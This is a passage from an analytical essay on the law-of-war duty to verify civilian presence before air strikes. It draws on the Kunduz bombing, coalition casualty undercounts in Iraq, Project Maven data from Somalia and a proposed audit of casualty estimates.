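If the drone records families carrying bedding through the east door, staff have to redo the casualty estimate, and the decision may go to a more senior commander. If nobody appears all evening and a neighbour says the college is locked, the reviewer can lower the top of the range and record why. Without an answer from either source, the range stays at 0 to 180, and the commander should see that range instead of a zero. Because this is a planned strike on a fixed site, it would be reasonable to block it until someone has tried to get those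 answers.

The second display is useful only because its designers allowed for displaced families. If they had used the standard density alone, the range would have been 0 to 0. The reviewer should also ask whether the college has a basement, since neither screen includes that information.

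## The legal duty to look for civilians before an attack

A screen can show a commander that nobody has looked inside the college next to a target. The law of war determines whether the commander must then look, wait or find someone to ask.

### What the treaty covers

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977 for wars between states. Four of its articles matter most here:

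- Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to minimise civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.
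- Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for schools, houses and other places that normally have a civilian use.
- Article 51 prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that "may be expected" would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality, and it concerns expected harm, not the harm an attack turns out to cause.

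None of these articles clearly requires an attacker to search for bystanders. The duty to verify in Article 57 applies to the target. The presumption in Article 50 protects a person who has been seen but whose status is in doubt, but it does not require an attacker to assume that an unobserved room has people in it.

Customary law fills part of this gap. It consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, and it generally applies even to states that have not joined a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of these rules in 2005. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces a court's summary of them. The summary includes a duty to do everything feasible to assess whether an attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, which requires trying to find out who is there. According to the summary, the rules on precautions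 and proportionality also apply in civil wars.

### The United States and Israel

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol. According to Marchant's *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz*, the US government said in 1987 that some of the Protocol's provisions reflected customary law, but it later criticised the methods of the ICRC's study. Voss (2025) reports in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that the US accepts customary duties to take feasible precautions to verify targets and to reduce the risk to civilians. Lawyers still disagree on whether constant care is a separate duty or only an introduction to the more specific ones.

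Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, and said that doubtful cases need careful verification before an attack. The Israeli government's report on the 2014 Gaza war discusses "roof knocks" as a precaution in the choice of means and methods, one of the categories in Article 57. Israel therefore seems to accept the main rules, although it may interpret them differently from its critics.

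The presumption of civilian status is more disputed. Until July 2023, the US Defense Department denied in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law contained one. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. According to Voss, the manual's standard for such decisions is "good faith". Some lawyers think this also requires the decision to be reasonable, while others think a sincere belief could be enough.

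The 2023 change is welcome, but it would do little for undetected people because the presumption applies to a person or object under consideration as a target, not to possible bystanders. Even when it applies, a wrong record can overturn it. The planners of the Minab strike had an old category code indicating that the school was military.

### What "feasible" means

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it defined feasible as "practicable or practically possible" in the situation the attacker faces, with both humanitarian and military needs taken into account. Spain and France used similar wording. A study group of the International Law Association supported this definition in *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017). The group would let an attacker leave out precautions only in exceptional cases.

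The British military manual lists what a commander should consider, including the urgency of the attack, how close civilians are and the risk to the commander's own troops. It notes that an air commander who draws up a target list from a distance has more time to decide than a tank commander facing enemy vehicles. On this reasoning, planners should check more carefully before a strike on a building that has stood for years.

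The 2015 US manual described the standard as one of "due regard or diligence, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible". It also counted the cost of a precaution "in terms of time, resources, or money". The study group objected to including money. A military may save a scarce weapon for an attack where it is needed more, but once it has supplied equipment to its forces, it cannot leave that equipment unused just to cut costs.

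Suppose a commander has one drone, ten targets and five hours before the planned attacks, and each target needs an hour of watching. Watching all ten is not feasible, but the commander should have a reason for choosing which five to watch and should ask whether the other five attacks can wait. According to *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare*, an attack must not go ahead if a lack of resources prevents the force from establishing that the target is military. The study group does not state an equally strict rule for a force that cannot establish who is nearby.

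The group also lists factors that affect how much checking a target needs, including the risk to civilians if the identification is wrong and past errors in similar situations or with similar sources. A method that has missed civilians before therefore calls for more checks the next time it is used.

### The reasonably well-informed person

In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of civilians in besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances could have expected from "reasonable use of the information available".

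This test rules out hindsight, but it does not excuse a commander who ignored a report they already had. It does not settle whether "available" information includes a report the commander could have obtained by asking. When a victim's status was in doubt, the judges also required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The doubt that protects a possible civilian before an attack therefore protects the accused at trial, so an acquittal does not show that the attacker took every feasible precaution.

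A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor went further in a 2000 report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It said a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Commanders and aircrew keep some discretion over which means to use. The duty begins before anyone has a particular target in mind, so a commander cannot meet it just by reading the target folder carefully.

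The committee applied this standard leniently. Marchant describes an attack on a convoy near Djakovica in April 1999, during which the pilots began to doubt that the vehicles were military. They stopped their strikes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and all attacks on the convoy ended after reports that it contained both military and civilian vehicles. The committee found no recklessness serious enough for criminal charges. Critics object that it confused the responsibility of a state with the guilt of individuals.

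### Two views of what a commander must know

Lawyers broadly agree that a commander's decision should be judged as it looked before the attack. They disagree about whether to count information the commander did not have but could have obtained. Either side can cite Britain's declaration, which refers to information "reasonably available" to commanders at the time.

One view is that commanders should be judged on the information they had. The best argument for it is that after almost any strike, investigators can think of one more check that would have found the victims. If leaving out that check were always a breach, commanders would be judged by hindsight. Another hour spent watching one house also keeps a drone from watching others, and a delay can lead to the deaths of soldiers or other civilians.

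The other view is that commanders must actively seek information. Article 57 strongly supports this, since verifying a target means taking steps to check it. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that decision-makers with even slight doubt "must call for additional information" and, if necessary, order more reconnaissance. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* also counts harm that the attacker should have known about from all available sources.

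The best argument for this view is that the alternative rewards an attacker for not looking. Suppose two commanders plan identical strikes, each next to an occupied house, and each has a spare drone. One sends the drone, sees 12 people enter the house, and now has to include them in the casualty estimate, choose a smaller bomb or wait. The other doesn't send the drone and expects no casualties. If only the information a commander already had mattered, the one who did not look would have more freedom to attack.

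The more convincing reading is that the rule includes a duty to seek information, because otherwise the words "everything feasible" would have little effect. The objection about hindsight helps explain why the duty must have limits. It remains difficult to say when the duty begins. The ICRC commentary refers to doubt, but an attacker who sees nobody on a screen may not have any.

One answer is that commanders already know they will need information about civilians, so they should arrange to collect it. Voss explains that US forces decide what to collect partly from a list of the commander's priorities, which rarely includes civilian objects. Before the 2017 assault on Raqqa, the US effort there had focused on finding senior terrorist leaders rather than understanding the civilian population. An officer who later approves a strike may in good faith see no sign of civilians because of what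 someone else decided to collect months earlier.

Ignorance should excuse an attacker who used the practicable means of looking and found no sign of civilians, or who had good reason not to wait. Ignorance is itself the breach when nobody made a practicable check that was likely to help, and nobody had a good reason to skip it. At al-Jadida, soldiers were under fire and cloud had reportedly blocked the drones, so the excuse has some force. At Minab, planners could have looked at a recent image of a fixed site. Just Security concludes that failing to verify such a site is a breach of Article 57, separate from the attack on a civilian building.

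A breach of this duty is not necessarily a war crime. Just Security argues that prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, would require intent and knowledge, which an error caused by old data would not show. But the UN fact-finding mission called the strike a war crime. Just Security considers prosecution for dereliction of duty, a US military offence that covers negligence, more realistic.

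### The 2009 Kunduz air strike

After an air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 4 September 2009, German courts had to decide how much a commander must find out before attacking. Taliban fighters had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank, and had brought in people from nearby villages to help drain the fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base, ordered the strike. The times below come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), except the first, which comes from the German judgment reproduced in Wedel's *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck*.

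| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:15 p.m. | The tankers get stuck, 7 kilometres from the German base |
| About 8 p.m. | An informant tells the base about the hijacking |
| About 12:15 a.m. | A surveillance aircraft finds the tankers |
| About 12:30 a.m. | The informant says that no civilians are there |
| 12:48 a.m. | The aircraft leaves because it is low on fuel |
| About 1:00 a.m. | Klein declares "troops in contact", although no German troops are in contact with the enemy |
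| About 1:10 a.m. | Two US F-15s arrive |
| 1:49 a.m. | The F-15s drop two 500-pound bombs |

The strike killed many people, including two boys, aged 12 and 8, whose father was a villager named Abdul Hanan. The cameras had recorded people around the tankers, so these civilians were misidentified rather than undetected in the sense used so far.

Klein had several reasons to think they were fighters. Marchant reports that the surveillance crew saw many people with small arms and rocket-propelled grenades. The area was a Taliban stronghold, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. There had also been warnings of an attack on the base with vehicles full of explosives. Prosecutors added that it was the middle of the night during Ramadan, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because many people who fast by day are awake at night.

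Klein's staff called the informant at least seven times, and he said each time that only insurgents were present. He had been reliable a few days earlier, and his description matched the infrared video. But the video could confirm only visible details, such as the emptying of the tankers, and not his claim that everyone there was a fighter, because the Taliban dressed like other Afghans.

Klein relied almost entirely on one informant to determine whether civilians were present. Seven calls could reveal whether the situation had changed, but not whether the informant had been right to begin with. Fischer-Lescano and Kommer, in *Compensation for collateral damage*, state that the informant was not at the site, got his information from unnamed contacts and was never adequately questioned. If they are right, the assurance passed from a contact to the informant, then through an interpreter and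 a captain to Klein.

### How the courts judged the strike

Federal prosecutors closed the criminal case in April 2010. They believed Klein's account that he had expected no civilian casualties, and concluded that he lacked the intent the crime required. They also argued that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. On that view, the strike would not have been prohibited even if Klein had known about the villagers, but he could still have been required to give a warning or use a different method.

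In October 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected compensation claims by two Afghans who had lost relatives. It held that German state liability law did not cover combat operations abroad and that Klein had done nothing wrong. In Wedel's translation, the judges say that commanders must try to "exhaust all available means of reconnaissance and communication", but cannot be blamed for facts that they "neither knew nor could know". So even a judgment in the commander's favour did not limit his responsibility to what he actually knew.

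The Court found that Klein had met this demanding standard with at least 20 minutes of continuous infrared video, the calls and the pilots' assessment. That is hard to accept, because the video could not distinguish villagers from fighters and the calls all went to the same source. Marchant explains that the pilots assumed the base had better information than they did, so they were not really an independent check either. One pilot told the other that "something doesn't feel right but I can't put my thumb on it", though it is unclear whether Klein heard this.

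The pilots repeatedly suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people. Klein refused, and the Court accepted that a warning would have defeated his aim of killing Taliban fighters. He could probably still have destroyed the tankers after a warning, because they were stuck. The prosecutors thought there was no time for more reconnaissance before the Taliban could recover the tankers or the fuel. But asking the informant how he knew that everyone was an insurgent would have taken a minute or two, so if nobody asked, that omission is the hardest to defend.

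Other inquiries were more critical. According to press reports cited by Marchant, a secret NATO report found that one human source was "inadequate" for such a complex target area. A German parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2011 that the strike should not have been ordered, but found Klein's decision understandable because he had acted to protect his soldiers. Both inquiries also considered NATO's own rules of engagement, which could be stricter than the law of war, so their findings do not directly contradict the courts.

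Hanan then took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. His case concerned only whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly. In February 2021 the Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate and had not violated it, but said Klein should not have taken part in the early inquiries. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls that finding on the investigation unconvincing. The judges did not decide whether Klein had taken all feasible precautions, so the ruling does not settle how much a commander has to find out before an attack.

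### Occupancy estimates and machine outputs

None of these judgments concerned a statistical estimate or a person detector, so whether they apply to such tools is open to argument. Voss writes that staff should ideally combine population density tables with other intelligence, which seems right. Using a table is reasonable when nothing better is feasible and life in the district is normal, but much harder to defend if the commander knows that displaced families have arrived.

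A general warning can be enough to create doubt, even if it names no particular house. US officers reportedly warned Israeli colleagues from November 2023 about the formula that estimated how many people remained in a house in Gaza. Anyone who heard the warning had a reason to check important estimates. The Israeli military had largely set the pace itself, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for not checking than it would be during an enemy attack.

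Commanders should also take records of past errors into account when estimating civilian presence. Suppose a force reviews 100 buildings that its files listed as empty and learns that 20 of them held 10 civilians each. The average for similar buildings is then 20 × 10 ÷ 100 = 2 civilians. "Expected" in Article 51 is not a statistical term, and there may be good evidence that the next building is empty. Without such evidence, a commander who knows the record and still assumes zero is not using the record reasonably.

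Machine outputs need the same scrutiny. Voss suggests asking of any intelligence how accurate it is, what else could explain it and what other source could disprove it. A "no people detected" message could also mean that everyone is indoors, and a neighbour might be able to disprove it. A reasonably well-informed commander should know that a camera can't see through a roof, but need not know a detector's exact recall. Just Security argues that nobody can delegate the legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm.

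Commanders may also misunderstand how certain their analysts are. Voss notes that intelligence and operations staff apply different standards when they use words about certainty. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, the person who could authorise it was told that the strike cell was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat. A commander cannot tell from such a phrase how much of the courtyard the analysts had seen.

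### Whether a displayed gap changes the duty

Displaying a coverage gap probably changes what a commander must do under either view of the law. If commanders are judged only on the information they had, one who read "rooms not observed by any source" knew that no source had observed those rooms. If they must also seek information, the display shows them where it is missing.

A gap in observation does not automatically prohibit an attack. Almost every strike in a town involves rooms that nobody has observed, and states have not accepted a rule that would ban nearly all such strikes. If a practicable check could close the gap, the commander should order it or have a good reason to go ahead without it. If no such check is available, the commander still has to allow for people in the unobserved rooms when choosing a weapon and deciding whether the expected harm would be excessive.

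Before the planned night attack on the warehouse, it would be feasible to watch the college's east door for an evening and to phone a neighbour, so doing neither would be hard to justify. If fighters in the warehouse were shooting at troops, a commander might lawfully attack without those checks. Even then, the commander would be wrong to treat the college as empty, because the screen shows its occupancy as unknown.

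Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that displayed a gap of this kind. According to Just Security, commanders are unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' mistake unless someone specifically warned them that the classification was wrong. The reported warnings were only about the age of the intelligence, so they may not meet that test. They are much stronger evidence of a failure to verify, because they included an instruction for staff to recheck the intelligence.

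A military might avoid coverage displays so that nobody can later prove what a commander knew. According to *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare*, the law does not require a force to buy any particular technology. But the duty to take precautions applies whatever technology a force uses, and an attacker must use a means it already has if that is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. By the same reasoning, a force would not break the law merely by lacking a coverage display, but it would struggle to justify switching one off to avoid leaving a record.

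## Finding out after a strike who was missed

Commanders can account for past errors only if somebody has recorded them. After a strike, investigators can try to establish how many people were at the site. Without that number, nobody can measure recall or the error of an occupancy estimate, and a military can use the same detector and density table for years without learning how many people these tools miss. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, argues that studying past harm helps forces learn, but notes that some people see this work as secondary to preventing harm.

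### What the military checks

Battle damage assessment is the military's study of what a strike hit and what effect it had, and a strike can do well in it even if it killed civilians. Cohen describes three phases in the US process. In the first two, analysts answer basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

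*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes how the US-led coalition against Islamic State investigated civilian deaths. Pilots and other staff watched the footage after each strike. If they noticed signs of civilians, or if an outside report arrived, the coalition reviewed its images, questioned the crew and decided whether the report was credible. Its own staff had reported most of the deaths it acknowledged, and it rejected the vast majority of outside reports. It did not routinely send investigators to the site, citing access and security.

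The Pentagon's 2023 policy calls for interviews with witnesses and survivors only "to the extent reasonably practical", according to InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*. The condition makes sense where a visit would be dangerous, but an officer could also use it to skip an interview that could be done safely by phone. The Joint Chiefs issued their own instruction on civilian harm in July 2024, according to Department of War (2026).

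The standard of proof also affects the published totals. The Department of Defense report for 2024 includes only cases in which the department concluded that civilian casualties were "more likely than not". Suppose the department receives ten reports of one death each, and each report has a 40% chance of being true. About four people have probably died, but the official count is zero. If each report had a 60% chance of being true, the official count would be ten, although about six people would probably have died. The rule is reasonable for a single case, but adding up the results does not give a good estimate of total deaths.

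### Missing the same people twice

Suppose 12 people are at a house, 2 in the yard and 10 indoors. A drone records only the 2 in the yard, so planners expect 2 casualties. The bomb collapses the house and kills all 12. Afterwards the drone records the 2 bodies in the yard but not the 10 under the rubble, whom the roof had hidden before the strike. The damage assessment therefore matches the estimate, and both are too low by 10.

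Checking the estimate therefore requires a source that does not depend on overhead imagery, such as a survivor, a neighbour or a hospital. A drone that stayed for hours might record people digging or carrying bodies, but it would be unavailable for other tasks.

Survivors can report deaths, but someone has to act on the report. Basim Razzo lived in one of the two Mosul homes that the coalition bombed in September 2015 after mistaking them for an Islamic State centre. Neighbours pulled him from the ruins, but his wife, daughter, brother and nephew died. Khan and Gopal trace what happened next:

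- Later that day, the coalition posted a video of the strike, with a caption calling the houses a car-bomb factory.
- In October 2015, after a relative had written about the deaths in a newspaper, an internal assessment found the report credible. The coalition left the four deaths out of its public count, which a spokesman later called "an administrative oversight".
- In February 2016, Razzo took a nine-page dossier to the US embassy in Baghdad. A military lawyer who received the case replied that nobody could prove US involvement.
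- In November 2016, a press officer told the reporters that the log had no entry for that date.
- In December 2016, the coalition confirmed that it had carried out the strike.

Razzo spoke fluent English, had relatives at American universities and could point to the coalition's own video. Most survivors have none of these advantages, so the deaths they report are probably even less likely to be counted.

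### A door-to-door survey in Iraq

Khan and Gopal tried to count the dead without waiting for reports. They chose three areas of northern Iraq recently held by Islamic State: the small town of Shura, the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited the site of every air strike they could identify from the period of its rule, 103 in all, including those nobody had complained about.

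At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. They excluded buildings that Iraqi troops had damaged in ground fighting or that residents had demolished in revenge. They also mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived, and checked every reported civilian death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

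The Iraqi Air Force had bombed the same areas, so the reporters asked US analysts to compare the 103 locations with the coalition's strike log. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the two reporters, gives the total for all the sites.

| Strikes included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
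| Within 600 metres of one | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | About 1 in 5 | 75 |
| Coalition's own data for all of Iraq | Over 14,000 | 89 | 466 |

About one in five strikes had killed a civilian, no matter how strictly the reporters matched sites to the log. The coalition's data imply a rate of one in 157, so the survey's rate was 31 times as high. The strictest group had only 30 strikes, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, but even 10% is far above the coalition's 0.6%.

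The figure of 31 is still an imperfect measure of underreporting, because the survey covered two towns and a city neighbourhood, while the coalition's data covered the whole country, presumably including strikes on fighters in open desert. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in where the bombs fell. The comparison of individual deaths is more convincing, because the coalition had not acknowledged any of the 75 deaths, including the 21 closest to its own logged strikes.

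Most of the likely biases would have made the survey's count too low. The survey excluded western Mosul, where the fighting was probably deadliest, and strikes after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the power to call them in. Gopal told Airwars that the coalition had unusually good informants in this region, and that families of Islamic State members had fled or been detained, so any children they had lost were missing from the count. The count could be too high if relatives described dead fighters as civilians, although the checks with officials should have caught some of these cases.

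Visiting the sites also helped to explain the deaths. In about half of the deadly strikes, the reporters found no Islamic State target nearby. After a strike near Qaiyara's rail yard killed a couple and three of their children, the reporters traced the informant, who had reported a mortar under some trees. Fighters had moved the mortar by the time the coalition acted, which video of the ruins could not have shown.

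The survey also exposed gaps in the strike log. An Air Force captain had told the reporters that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. According to the log, the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but a video posted by the coalition showed a direct hit on the plant. The log also omitted a strike on the town's main bridge. A spokesman said the coalition had made several strikes within an hour and logged only one. These gaps matter because the coalition most often rejected reports of deaths on the grounds that it had no record of a strike there.

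More than a month before publication, the reporters sent the coalition names, photographs and contact details for the cases within 360 metres of a logged strike. Three weeks after the article appeared, they had received no reply about any of those cases. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the coalition, had earlier argued that critics could not match its detailed assessments. The reporters had better evidence from the ground, though his argument is fair for cockpit video and secret intelligence. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who ran the air campaign, told them that finding the truth required "a combination of both".

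### Official files and remote monitoring

The military counted 1,417 civilians killed in Iraq and Syria, according to Khan's 2021 article on its casualty files, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. Khan found that officials had dismissed many reports with little investigation and left hundreds of deaths uncounted. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed houses near Tokhar, Syria, in which villagers were sheltering. The forces had mistaken the houses for three Islamic State staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters.

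Counting a dead civilian as a fighter lowers the civilian count and raises the number of fighters killed, so a strike that went badly wrong looks accurate in the records. In Somalia, the US military first counted a woman and child killed near El Buur in 2018 as "terrorists", according to The Intercept (2019).

Airwars researchers work remotely, collecting local news, social media posts, reports by aid and rights groups, and military statements, then grading each allegation by the strength of the evidence. In October 2017, Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 civilians in Iraq, about six times the official total. This method can cover a whole war at little risk to the researchers, but it depends on someone having published a report. In Qaiyara, Khan and Gopal learned of two children whose deaths nobody had reported.

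The ground survey gives a rough idea of how much such monitoring can miss. In central Qaiyara, 13 strikes had killed civilians, and Khan recalled that at least two of them definitely matched Airwars' records. If those were the only matches, Airwars had recorded about 15% of the deadly strikes there. Its director said that local reporting in Iraq was weaker than in other countries it monitored, so the share may be higher elsewhere.

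Remote monitoring did much better in Yemen. Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in two months of US strikes in 2025, according to Middle East Eye (2025). In 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two of those strikes had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). That is over 60% of Airwars' minimum for the campaign, so its total does not look inflated.

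### Assessments that nobody made

After the Minab school strike, analysts finished the first two phases of damage assessment within a week, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July 2026, nobody had ordered the third phase, an in-depth assessment. Cohen's sources said this was unprecedented for a notable strike.

A US official told Cohen that the separate Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the third phase. The official said the strike needed an inquiry by people outside the agencies involved, and that this could not run at the same time as the third phase. One of the sources said both could have gone ahead. There is a good case for keeping the DIA from judging a failure that involved its own database. But the third phase would have described what happened without assigning blame, and the investigators could have used it as evidence.

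The sources suggested that leaders also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-phase DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. This motive is plausible, but the sources were inferring what other people were thinking. It is clearer that officers preparing new strikes could not learn from the investigation's interviews, because Central Command restricted access to them while US forces were still bombing Iran.

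A third phase would probably not have improved the count of the dead, since it relies on satellite images and other intelligence. The Minab prosecutor's count is already more detailed than anything analysts could produce from overhead images.

Sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had stopped doing damage assessments after strikes on low-ranking militants in Gaza to save time, and that they did not know how many civilians each strike had killed. The army's reply described how it assessed targets before an attack but did not address this claim. The claim is consistent with what officers told The New York Times, that the military rarely counted dead civilians.

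### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Missing counts also make it hard to tell whether AI has made strikes safer. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's computer vision reached a base there. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures, and the last row is derived from them.

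| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. With so few strikes, the rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance.

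Other changes happened at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. As of early 2020, the White House had neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Intercept (2020). Donald Bolduc, who then commanded US special operations forces in Africa, said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Shabibi also mentions approval of strikes at lower levels and greater use of contractors.

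The looser rules took effect in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. It would be better to divide the data into three periods, with breaks in March and December 2017. If the toll per strike rose in March and then levelled off, the rules would be a more likely cause than Maven. Gopal saw a sharp rise in civilian deaths in eastern Mosul within about two weeks of the December 2016 rule change, which suggests that approval rules can greatly affect how many civilians die.

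Nobody outside the military knows which strikes in Somalia used Maven, and the military may not know either. A US spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Shabibi accepts that firm conclusions about AI's role are almost impossible. The headline suggests a causal link that the data cannot establish. The article's narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is better supported, but the same data could not have revealed a modest improvement.

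One case in the article shows that detecting more people can lead to more deaths. During the 2019 raid on Islamic State's leader near Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, which prevented a false negative but did not establish who was in the vehicle. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

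### The case that AI can reduce harm

CNA makes the most detailed case for using AI to protect civilians. Defense One (2024) quotes two of its proposals. Software could compare the image behind a casualty estimate with a newer one and flag differences, which might reveal tents put up since the estimate. It could also watch the area around a target and warn of new arrivals, which would address the transient civilians whom the US estimate leaves out. Both ideas match known causes of civilian deaths, but they are proposals, not results from real strikes.

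There is some direct evidence that finding people before a strike can save them. Officers in Qatar showed Khan and Gopal a video in which warning shots near a shed in Syria made two people run out before the attack. The coalition chose the video, and we can't tell from one success how often warnings work. Palantir told Shabibi that Maven is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures in the published reply.

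To test these claims, a military would have to record which software it used for each strike and how many people the strike harmed. But the available information is shrinking. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

### An audit of the estimates

Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that no US rule requires an independent audit after grave civilian harm. An audit that began only after known disasters would miss strikes whose victims nobody reported. A better one would work like this:

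1. Before each strike, staff save the occupancy and casualty estimates, the number of people detected and the software used, in a file that nobody can later change.
2. Auditors draw a random sample of all strikes, including those with no reported deaths. They build the list from weapons records as well as the strike log, since the log may be incomplete.
3. An independent team visits each site without knowing the estimates, and counts everyone who was there, including people who escaped unhurt.
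4. An inspector with access to the secret files compares the two sets of numbers and publishes the overall errors.

The team has to count survivors because a casualty estimate can be right by luck. Suppose staff expected 20 people in the affected part of a building, applied a casualty factor of 0.25, and predicted 5 casualties. After the strike, the team learns that 60 people were there and 5 were hurt. The casualty estimate was right, but staff had missed two-thirds of the people, and the next strike on such a building could cause far more casualties.

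Strikes with an estimate of zero belong in the sample too. The table shows invented results for 100 strikes.

| Casualties predicted for the strike | Strikes | Total predicted | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 64 |
| 1–5 | 15 | 40 | 28 |
| 6 or more | 5 | 50 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 119 |

An auditor who checked only the 20 strikes with predicted casualties would find 55 casualties where staff had expected 90, and would conclude that the method overestimates casualties. Across the full sample, the estimates were too low, because strikes also harmed people in places that staff thought were empty.

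A sample of 100 strikes is large enough to estimate roughly how often strikes kill civilians. If 20 of them had, the true rate would probably be between 13% and 29%. The sample is too small to measure the average death toll reliably, because a single strike like al-Jadida can kill more civilians than dozens of others combined. Auditors could investigate every strike with a large reported toll and sample the rest, as long as they kept the two groups separate when calculating the totals.

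Two reporters and their helpers visited nearly 150 sites in Iraq in about 15 months, so a military could manage an audit of this size. According to Hudson, US forces carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran, so a 1% sample would be 135 sites.

Getting to the sites is harder than paying for the visits. Khan and Gopal could work in Qaiyara because Islamic State had lost the town. American investigators cannot simply go to Iran, and a team escorted by the Iranian government might hear only what officials wanted it to hear. In such places, auditors could phone relatives, compare hospital and burial records, and ask a neutral organisation to do the count. Waiting until the fighting ends would be safer, but by then people would have moved away and builders would have cleared the rubble. If a strike killed a whole family of newcomers, the neighbours may never have known their names.

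Auditors should account for the sites they cannot reach, which may well be the most dangerous ones. Suppose they reach 80 of 100 sites and find civilian deaths at 16. The rate for the full sample is then between 16%, if none of the other 20 strikes killed a civilian, and 36%, if all did. Publishing that range would be more honest than reporting only 20%, the rate at the sites they reached, and later reaching even a few of the missing sites would narrow it.
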